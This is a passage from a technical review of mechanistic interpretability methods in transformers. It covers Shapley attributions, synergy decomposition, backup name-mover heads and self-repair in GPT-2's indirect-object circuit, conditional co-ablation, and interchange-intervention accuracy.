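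This affects how to read faithfulness, which researchers measure by ablating everything outside a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express it as the drop in logit difference, so a perfectly faithful circuit scores 0, and the IOI circuit scores 1.44. Noising all the heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit account for 39 per cent of that drop if the researcher noises them first, which is the only case faithfulness measures, and −29 per cent if the researcher noises the circuit first.

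The score also includes every interaction among the 118 heads. A result near 0 could mean that the heads outside the circuit do nothing for the task, or that they have substantial effects that cancel out. Ablating subsets of these heads separately can distinguish the two cases, at least for the subsets chosen.

### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard way of dividing a joint result when the separate contributions do not sum to the total. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its players. To apply it to patching, a researcher noises the heads one after another, records how much further the output drops with each head, and averages each head's drops over every possible order.

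*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The heads' shares add up to their joint effect. Two heads that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a head that never makes a difference gets zero. If a researcher adds two output measures together, each head's share for the combined measure is the sum of its shares for the two.

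In the AND case, whichever head the researcher noises first causes the whole drop of 1, and the second causes none. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. In the OR case the first causes no drop and the second causes all of it, which again gives 0.5 each. The Shapley value can also be written in terms of cross-interactions, as Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, does for a general measure of what a group of heads achieves:

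```
share of A = N(A) + 1/2 of each pair term that includes A
                  + 1/3 of each three-head term that includes A + ...
```

The Shapley value divides the interaction of −0.503 equally between L8H6 and L5H5. L8H6's share is then 0.96, or 54 per cent of the joint effect, and L5H5's is 0.83, or 46 per cent. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that L8H6 accounts for 54 per cent of the effect, but the figure is an average over both orderings of the heads and applies only to this pair.

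Because the Shapley value is an average, it doesn't show how the heads work together. Two heads get 0.5 each whether they combine by AND, OR or a simple average, although noising one head destroys the behaviour in the first case, does nothing in the second and halves it in the third. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide one head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which requires eight combinations of clean and corrupted parts. Here the average can also hide effects that cancel. In the earlier name-mover example, replacing either the attention pattern or the values lowers the head's contribution by 4, and replacing both leaves it unchanged. Whichever part is replaced first causes a drop of 4, and replacing the other undoes it. Both parts therefore have a Shapley value of 0, even though replacing either one alone reverses the head's contribution.

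The shares also depend on which heads are in the calculation. If any one of three heads is enough for the behaviour, each gets a third of the effect. A researcher who knows of only two of them will calculate a share of 0 for both, because the third is never patched and maintains the behaviour. Calculating the shares exactly requires a joint patch for every subset of heads, about 67 million for the IOI circuit, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample of subsets.

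### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single share with three numbers. They ablate a chosen list of heads and restore them in different combinations. They record each head's gain, which is how much restoring it improves the output, for every combination of the other heads.

```
unique      = smallest gain in any combination
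redundant   = gain when restored alone − smallest gain
synergistic = largest gain in any combination − gain when restored alone
```

The three parts add up to the head's largest gain, and they separate the cases that share a Shapley value of 0.5:

| Output | Gain of A alone | Gain of A with B present | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
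| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Aghilar and colleagues also prove that scores for pairs can fail completely. In their example, the output is 1 when an odd number of three random binary inputs equal 1, so predicting it better than chance requires knowing all three. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter. The three-part split gives each input a synergistic part of 0.5 and sets the other two parts to zero. They present this as an exact result for a minimal case, not as a limit on every system.

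In GPT-2 small, they applied the split to ten heads of the IOI circuit, using mean ablation and all 1,024 combinations. They highlight three heads as nearly invisible to ordinary single-head patching but important in combination:

| Head | Gain when restored alone | Synergistic part | Noising effect measured by Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H0 | −0.235 | 1.018 | 0.378 |
| L9H9 | −0.052 | 0.586 | 0.294 |
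| L4H11 | −0.020 | 0.461 | 0.451 |

The claim holds only for the single-head score in the first column, which Aghilar and colleagues equate with activation patching. They obtain it by restoring one head while the other nine remain ablated. A restored name mover receives no signal from the S-inhibition heads, so it has little information with which to favor "Mary". Ordinary noising starts from the intact model and ranks the three heads 10th, 12th and 7th out of 144. The split does show that their usefulness depends on other heads, but a researcher who noised each head in turn would not have missed them.

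For pairs, the method largely agrees with the cross-interactions. L5H5 and the S-inhibition heads have an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of only 0.003, as one would expect of a chain. The results within groups are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs from the same group as mainly redundant, but the three name movers average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy.

Because the parts come from the best and worst combinations, one unusual combination can determine a head's score. The parts also depend on which heads are included. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads (a list that differs from the original circuit in three places), L9H9's synergistic part rose from 0.586 to 2.560, and the gain from restoring L8H6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017. Three numbers describe how a head combines with others better than a single number does, but they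 apply only within the chosen set of heads.

### Choosing a set of heads

Since single scores do not predict joint effects, a researcher has to test sets of heads directly to find a small set that matters. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this in Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct, changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They called this change the count effect and looked for heads responsible for it.

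1. Rank all heads by how much their direct contribution to the preference changes with the count, and keep 192.
2. Test these heads one at a time and keep 48.
3. Starting from an empty set, repeatedly add the head that most improves the score of the whole set, up to 12 heads.

Greedy selection builds a set of heads by adding the best next head at each step. The score is the average of two tests, each of which changes the whole set at the last token in a single run. The removal test sets the heads' outputs to zero. The recovery test replaces them with their average outputs at the other count, first from high to low and then from low to high.

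```
removal  = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |count effect|
recovery = 1 − |count effect − change caused by the patch| / |count effect|
```

Suppose the count effect is 2.0 and ablating the set of heads leaves 0.4, so removal is 0.8. If patching in one direction shifts the preference by 1.5, recovery is 0.75. If patching in the other direction shifts it by 2.6, recovery is 0.7, because the 0.6 overshoot counts as an error. The average recovery is 0.725, and the set's score is about 0.76.

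The two tests can catch each other's blind spots. Ablation might reduce the count effect merely by disrupting the model, without showing that the heads carry the difference between the counts. A patch might change the preference even though other heads would maintain the count effect without the patched ones. Li and colleagues ran the search separately for four arrangements of the symbols:

| Arrangement | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
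|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had removal scores of only 0.02 to 0.07, so the selected heads matter. But the number of heads changes with the arrangement, so a claim that one head is responsible for the count effect would hold only when all the Bs come first.

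Greedy selection does not guarantee the best set. If any one of three heads can maintain a behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect, so a search that scored only removal might choose less important heads instead. The recovery test reduces this risk, but the first step ranks heads by direct contribution and can still drop those that work mainly through later components. A standard guarantee for greedy search also requires that adding a head never makes the set worse. When Li and colleagues checked this in pools of eight heads, 17 to 31 per cent of additions lowered the score. Within those pools, the greedy set scored at most 0.043 below the best set of the same size, but this is weak evidence about the full pool of 48.

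The selected set need not be the only good one either. In the shuffled arrangement, repeating the search with different random prompts gave different sets, and some pairs had only five heads in common out of the nine that appeared in at least one of the two. Li and colleagues note that a compact set is not necessarily unique or the smallest possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews similar evidence from IOI, where different sentence templates lead to systematically different circuits.

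In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for alternative sets of connections in GPT-2 that could do IOI while every other connection carried zeros. They penalised the second search for reusing connections from the first. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of those in either set. With either set, the model favoured the right name on every test prompt. The researchers later found a working set of three connections, and could still find other good sets after excluding any one of the three.

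Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task through many mechanisms at once, each a valid explanation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that more than one small set of connections can perform the task. Their accuracy measure records only which name the model scores higher, not by how much, and zero ablation puts the model in states it rarely or never enters on its own. When they removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, although all but 96 of the second set's connections remained. Either those 96 connections are crucial, or the second set works only when the connections around it are switched off.

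## Backup heads and self-repair

A head can perform most of a task and still have a small noising effect, because other heads may make up for its loss. The three name movers in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small are the standard example. When Gong and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with zeros, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. In the intact model, these heads directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, more than four times as much as the eight backup name movers together.

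"The name movers are responsible for the behaviour" can therefore mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result for the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs these heads | Remove them from the intact model | The logit difference falls by 0.28 |
| These heads normally do the work | Measure their direct contribution in the intact model | They contribute 2.52 |
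| Other heads could do the work | Remove them and measure what the others contribute | The backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 |

The name mover heads normally produce the behaviour, but it mostly survives without them because other heads compensate through self-repair. A noising score measures only how much the behaviour depends on having a head intact, so a low score can't show that the head contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

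### Where the compensation comes from

Gong and colleagues also removed the backups, alone and together with the name movers:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of removing random sets of 11 heads were roughly additive. The backups contribute 0.30 while the name movers are working and 1.02 once the name movers are removed. With all 11 heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so other heads also support the right answer.

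The direct contributions show how the rest of the model changes when the name movers are removed:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

About half of the compensation comes from heads outside the list of backups, probably much of it from the negative name movers. One of these, L10H7, works by copy suppression, so it has less to suppress when the name movers no longer write "Mary". McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after ablating the name movers. They attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair to L10H7 and L11H10, and found that the backup heads compensate by a qualitatively different mechanism. The word "backup" describes only the heads that help more after the ablation, but the behaviour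 also survives partly because other heads suppress the correct name less.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters for the output, since a larger direct contribution doesn't prove that it does. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, which suggests that other components partly compensate when the backups can't respond.

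### Self-repair outside the IOI circuit

Self-repair's best-known name, the Hydra effect, comes from a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who studied whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), McGrath's team replaced activations with values from other prompts for the same task and found that other layers compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top prediction. Because they studied whole layers, their results do not identify which heads were involved.

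Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. They used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which the model was trained, and replaced each head's output with its output on other text. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that does not show up in the logit:

```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect
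```

If a head's direct effect falls by 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.4, self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects, to measure repair of the head's main role rather than noise. They found imperfect self-repair for many heads in later layers. Ablating these heads still changed the logits slightly but noticeably.

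Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head can shrink the divisor applied to the other components' outputs, which can produce self-repair even if none of those outputs change. They attributed another part to a few late MLP neurons that counteract the head in the intact model and do so less after the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

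The share of self-repair due to normalisation depends on the task and on what a study counts as repair. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their intact values on IOI, the backup heads kept 81 per cent of the growth in their effects, so normalisation accounted for about a fifth of that growth. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked on a true-or-false task.

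### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher who does not know the backups in advance may be unable to find them by testing heads in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and let b be the output of a possible backup, normally 1:

```
output = q + (1 − q) · b
```

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero, so b looks like a head that has nothing to do with the task. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on b.

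Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each head in both states:

1. Choose the primary set, here the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each of the other 141 heads in turn and record how all the logits change.
3. Remove the primary set. Ablate each of the 141 heads again and record how the logits change from this new starting point.
4. Convert each set of logit changes into one number, the size of the effect.
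5. Subtract the size in the intact model from the size after removal, and rank the heads by this growth.

If p is the probability of each token in the clean run and v is the change in its logit, then the size of an effect is the variance of v, with likely tokens weighted more heavily:

```
size(v)   = average over prompts of  Σ p · (v − mean v)²     where mean v = Σ p · v
growth(u) = size(effect of u, primary set removed) − size(effect of u, primary set present)
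```

Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In the intact model, ablating a head lowers the likelier token's logit by 1, so the size is 0.09. After the primary set is removed, ablating the same head lowers that logit by 2, so the size is 0.36 and the growth is 0.27. A head whose ablation has the same size in both states has zero growth, even if that size is large.

The score uses the size of an effect but ignores its direction. A head can therefore rank high by becoming more harmful, and a head that becomes less harmful can rank low even though the change helps preserve the behaviour.

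#### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
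| Effect of ablating each head after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the states. Even so, only four of the eight documented backups rank in the top eight, and about six rank in the top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them gave 0.984 and placed all eight backups in the top 20.

To check whether the ranking depends on which heads are removed, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets closest to the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal moved the model's output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40. The backups' high ranks are therefore specific to removing the name movers.

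Ranking heads in the intact model by how much they attend to the right name also finds these backups, with a score of 0.96 and no ablation. This requires knowing that name movers attend to that name, which a researcher studying a new task would not know. It also benefits from all eight backups being in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the score for ranking by attention fell to 0.788, while the score for ranking by growth remained at 0.909.

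#### Completing a circuit

A good circuit should respond to the loss of its name movers the same way the full model does. To measure incompleteness, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated in the second case, and took the difference between the two effects. Without the backups, the circuit's incompleteness was 0.47. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation lowered it to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50.

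This measure does not show that the added heads are the backups. Heads chosen only for their large effects after removal gave an even lower incompleteness, 0.18, though they included just one of the eight. In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups, and compared the results prompt by prompt. They describe the match as close, but the logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 for random heads. The full output distributions matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for random heads.

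Nobody has labelled the backup heads in other models, so Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on eight of them, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring the damage from removing the heads it chose. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and removed its four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the four with ten random heads. Removing the four with ten heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did more damage than using the method's ten in three of the eight models, and the best gradient method did slightly more damage on average. The selected heads therefore matter for the behaviour, but the results give less reason to prefer conditional co-ablation over simpler scores.

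Conditional co-ablation can identify what might replace a known mechanism, but the analyst must first find that mechanism and supply its heads as the primary set. On IOI, supplying one name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four heads from outside the circuit to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair looks like a reaction because researchers usually compare only two states, with a component present or removed. They varied the strength of the component's signal instead. Their main experiments used four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the asserted fact.

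In each model, the researchers identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to values on a common scale:

```
midpoint = average of the neuron's values on the two prompts
dose λ   = (value given to the neuron − midpoint) / (clean value − midpoint)
```

A dose of 1 is the clean value, 0 is the midpoint (which carries no information about which statement is true), and −1 is the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement then gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2. This pushes towards "false" more strongly than the false statement does, although a researcher might describe it as removing the signal. The dose also varies between pairs. On IOI, replacing a name mover's output with its mean gave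 a median dose of about 0, but for L9H6 the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of pairs.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. They swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner prompt, keeping the core at the matching dose in both runs, and recorded the drop in the answer's advantage. They describe the results with a straight line:

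```
contribution at dose λ = own + γ · λ
```

Here γ is the slope, and "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, and a unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One counterweight in Gemma has a slope of −0.727 and an "own" value of −0.332 on true statements. On the line, its contribution is −1.06 in the clean model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. The unit shifts gradually from opposing the right answer to supporting it, with no point at which it switches on.

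Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most of the 68 were in MLPs, where 49 were single neurons and one was a direction in an output matrix. The other 18 were single channels or directions within attention heads.

The figure of 68 is also stronger evidence that the units respond than that their response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's chi-squared error. The curvature was small, and the researchers accept that the test shows a smooth response but not specifically a linear one. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

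### Whether removal recruits anything

Ahmad and colleagues conclude from these lines that the later unit already depends on the core in the clean model, and that removing the core's signal releases an existing opposition rather than recruiting a backup.

They tested this for whole heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The core was L9H6 and L9H9, two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads they tested in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times that of the next head. L10H1 and L10H6 had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. L11H10's response was curved, but it became linear when the researchers fixed L10H7 together with the core, so most of the curvature seems to come from signals that pass through L10H7.

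The count of seven depends on the convention used in the analysis. Under the one Ahmad and colleagues used for the larger models, all ten heads have a reliable slope, though the line predicts the intermediate doses less well. In their table, they also list L11H6 as a backup name mover under Wang and colleagues' classification, but it is not among the eight that Wang and colleagues listed. Gong and colleagues independently found signs that L11H6 acts as a backup. Of the eight documented backups, four follow the line, two are flat, and the other two, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot respond to the core because they are in the same layer.

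"Release of an opposition" describes L10H7 well, since that head lowers the right answer's logit in the clean model and does so less as the name movers weaken. The phrase fits L10H2 less well, because noising that head in the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.05. On that measure L10H2 already helps slightly, and its negative slope means it helps more as the name movers weaken. Both heads count as counterweights because the definition depends only on the slope.

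The disagreement with Gong and colleagues is also smaller than it appears. In their example of a perfectly dormant backup, the backup's effect is 1 − q, where q is the strength of the primary heads' signal. The effect is 0 with the primary heads intact, 0.5 with their signal at half strength and 1 with the signal gone. Because this relationship is linear, even a small drop in the signal produces a proportional increase in the backup's effect. The same head is therefore "dormant" when judged by its effect in the clean model and a counterweight when judged by its response to small changes. The two accounts would conflict over a head that stayed inactive until most of the primary signal had gone.

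Gong and colleagues looked at partial removal too, by scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average effect of then ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, with no sign of a threshold. This supports the view that the backups depend on the name movers even before ablation. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues' lines also run through averages over prompts. If a head switched on abruptly at a different strength on each prompt, its average response could still look like a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out units that become active only after ablation.

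If the dependence does exist in the clean model, researchers may be able to predict, without removing anything, which heads will compensate. For the ten IOI heads, Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query weights respond to what the core writes. The strength of this response had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the slope, while the key and value weights showed no such relationship. The name movers therefore seem to influence later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend. Ten heads in one model are too few to establish a general method of prediction.

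### Backups that do not respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the documented backups become more important when the name movers are missing. They measured each head's noising effect in the intact model and again after noising all three name movers with values from three-name prompts. Four of the backups behave much like name movers, which makes them the most likely substitutes, but the effects of three of these (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) changed by at most 0.02.

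Other heads changed much more. L10H2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2 went from harming the task, at −0.36, to helping it, at +0.24. The largest change was in L10H7, a negative name mover, which went from −1.25 to +0.27. The heads that respond most are largely the same ones that have steep slopes in the dose experiment:

| Head | Group | Change in noising effect after noising the name movers | Slope in the dose experiment |
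|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012, not reliably different from 0 |
| L11H9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 | Backup | between −0.02 and +0.02 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 | Backup | between −0.02 and +0.02 | −0.004, not reliably different from 0 |
| L9H0 | Backup | between −0.02 and +0.02 | none, since it is in the core's layer |

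The results agree even though the experiments used different replacements and different pairs of prompts. This agreement also fits Ahmad and colleagues' prediction, derived from their line, that the heads with the steepest negative slopes should gain most whichever fixed replacement a researcher uses.

L9H0 doesn't respond to removing the name movers because none of them is in an earlier layer. Two are in its own layer and the third is in the next, so their outputs can't affect its input. The same is true of L9H7. Removing the name movers can change how later layers use these two heads' outputs, but not the outputs themselves.

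How Wang and colleagues chose the backups probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. They replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over three-name prompts, then selected heads whose direct effect after this removal exceeded a 2 per cent threshold. A head that already wrote "Mary" in the intact model could therefore pass without changing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured how much a head's direct effect grew after the removal.

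They also measured total effects rather than direct ones. A backup's direct contribution could grow while its total effect stayed the same, if a later head such as L11H10 suppressed the extra support for "Mary". The choice of measure can matter a lot, as it does for L10H6. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, after the name movers were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an increase of 0.10 in its noising effect, while Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero.

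The type of ablation seems to matter less for finding backups. Gong and colleagues got a ROC-AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 with conditional co-ablation, whether they used zeros, means, values from other IOI prompts or random values with a matching spread. However, these scores describe the eight backups as a group and could be high even if several heads did not respond. None of the four replacements came from three-name prompts. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure each backup's direct and total effects before and after removal, using several replacements on the same prompts.

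Until then, "backup name mover" is a safer label for the group than for its individual heads. L10H2 contributes more when the name movers are missing, and both experiments that tested it individually support this. L10H10 helps the model choose "Mary" whether or not the name movers are working, and its noising effect gives little reason to call it a substitute for them.

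## What it takes to show that a head carries a computed variable

Wang and colleagues claim that the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name to the end of the sentence. The claim is ambiguous, since "this head carries the variable" can mean four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The variable can be decoded from the head's output | A simple classifier trained on the head's output predicts the variable on new prompts |
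| The head transmits the variable | Giving the head an output with another value of the variable changes the model's answer to match |
| The head computes the variable | The head transmits it, and no position the head reads from already contains it |
| The head is the variable's only carrier | The head transmits it, and changing the variable everywhere else leaves the answer the same |

A variable can be decodable from a head's output even if later layers don't use it. Suppose a head writes two numbers, one for the repeated name's position and one for its identity, and later layers use only the position. A classifier could recover the name perfectly, but replacing the identity number would never change the answer. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit may be a real case. They attend to the first occurrence of the repeated name, so the name can probably be decoded from what they write.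 But when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the logit difference changed by less than 8 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads.

The S-inhibition heads transmit the position without computing it. From the last token they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but their output depends on where the first "John" is. Earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

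L0H1, a duplicate token head, is a good candidate for a head that computes the variable. It is in the first layer, so it reads only embeddings, each of which contains one token and its position. The embedding at the second "John" therefore doesn't indicate that the name has occurred before. If L0H1's output there depends on the position of the first "John", the head itself must have matched the two. However, L0H10, L3H0 and the induction heads also signal that position. Wang and colleagues also left out some checks of the duplicate token heads' weights, such as whether their value and output matrices copy positions.

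### One interchange intervention

The interchange intervention is the test for transmission, and it is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activation in the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with two-digit addition.

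1. Write the algorithm. Add the ones digits. If the sum is 10 or more, set the carry to 1, otherwise to 0. Then add the tens digits and the carry.
2. Choose two prompts. The base prompt is 17 + 75, where the carry is 1. The source prompt is 11 + 71, where it is 0. The tens digits are the same in both, and both answers end in 2.
3. Predict. Run the algorithm on 17 + 75 with the carry set to 0. It returns 82 instead of 92.
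4. Swap. Run the network on 17 + 75, but replace the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 11 + 71.
5. Compare. If the network also outputs 82, the intervention supports the hypothesis.

One weakness of this pair is that the source prompt's own answer is 82, so an activation that held the entire answer would pass too. Mueller and colleagues also give the pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, for which each possibility gives a different answer. Without the carry, the algorithm returns 32 for 17 + 25. A swap that does nothing gives 42, and one that moves the whole answer gives 77. But these prompts have less in common, so the swap may disturb other things.

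For a head and a variable X, the condition is

```
network( base prompt, head set to its output on the source prompt )
   = algorithm( base prompt, X set to its value on the source prompt )
```

Exact causal abstraction requires this for every pair of prompts and every variable in the algorithm. A natural algorithm may not fit. For example, Mueller and colleagues searched the residual streams of two language models for the carry and found results at chance in Gemma-2 2B. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best match was 65 per cent, which they describe as a faint sign of success.

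### What 80 per cent accuracy means

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Several very different situations can produce a score of 80 per cent.

Suppose the algorithm predicts a changed answer on 40 of 100 pairs and no change on the other 60. A swap that never changes the answer scores 60 per cent. A score of 80 per cent could mean that the swap worked on only half of the 40 pairs that tested it. The score therefore depends on how the researcher chose the pairs. In the addition task, about half of randomly drawn source prompts leave the carry unchanged, so Mueller and colleagues added pairs that always require a different answer.

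Now suppose all 100 pairs require a different answer, and the swap lowers the logit difference by exactly 3 every time. If the logit difference before the swap exceeds 3 on 20 pairs, the accuracy is again 80 per cent, even though the head transmitted the variable equally well on every pair. The score would be the same if the head carried the variable on 80 pairs and nothing on the other 20. Neither case supports the claim that the head holds 80 per cent of the variable.

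Rival hypotheses can also reach 80 per cent accuracy on the same model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions. Of the two natural algorithms for this task, one works from the inside of the brackets outwards, and the other first rewrites the expression by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". They tested variables from both algorithms in the model's eleventh layer. When they required 80 per cent accuracy, each variable they compared was acceptable on all 64 possible expressions.

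Even perfect accuracy on a swap test does not show that the model has computed a variable. In another experiment, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, each from 1 to 10, and swapped a learned 256-dimensional subspace of the residual stream between inputs. The test for the complete sum succeeded on every pair in every layer. But in the early layers, the three numbers could still be swapped one by one, so the model had not yet added them. The test succeeded there because swapping all three numbers also swaps their sum. A test of an intermediate variable is informative only if the swap leaves unchanged something else that the algorithm still needs.

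### Which name is repeated, and where it stands

A whole-head swap moves both the identity of the repeated name and the place where it first occurs, so Wang and colleagues separated the two through the choice of source prompt. With "Mary and John ... John" as the base prompt, their results for the four S-inhibition heads together were:

| Names in the source prompt | Repeated name | Its first place | Logit difference after the swap |
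|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom ... Tom | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary ... John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

The most revealing source prompt is "John and Mary ... John". Its right answer is "Mary", the same as in the base prompt, so patching heads that only passed on the answer would leave the output unchanged. But patching made the model prefer "John", so the heads must have passed on a position, which held "John" in the source prompt and "Mary" in the base prompt.

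The averages also fit a simple formula. Let each variable be 1 if it matches the base prompt and −1 if it points to the other name. Three of the four results then give

```
logit difference = 0.195 + 1.085 · identity + 2.27 · position
```

An unrelated name refers to neither person, so its identity value is 0. The formula predicts 2.465 for that case, close to the measured 2.45. On this scale, position has about twice the effect of identity.

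The experiment leaves "position" ambiguous, because exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes three things at once: the name's place in the text, its order among the names and its distance from the second mention. Adding a phrase before or between the names would help separate these.

### How the benchmark scores the two variables

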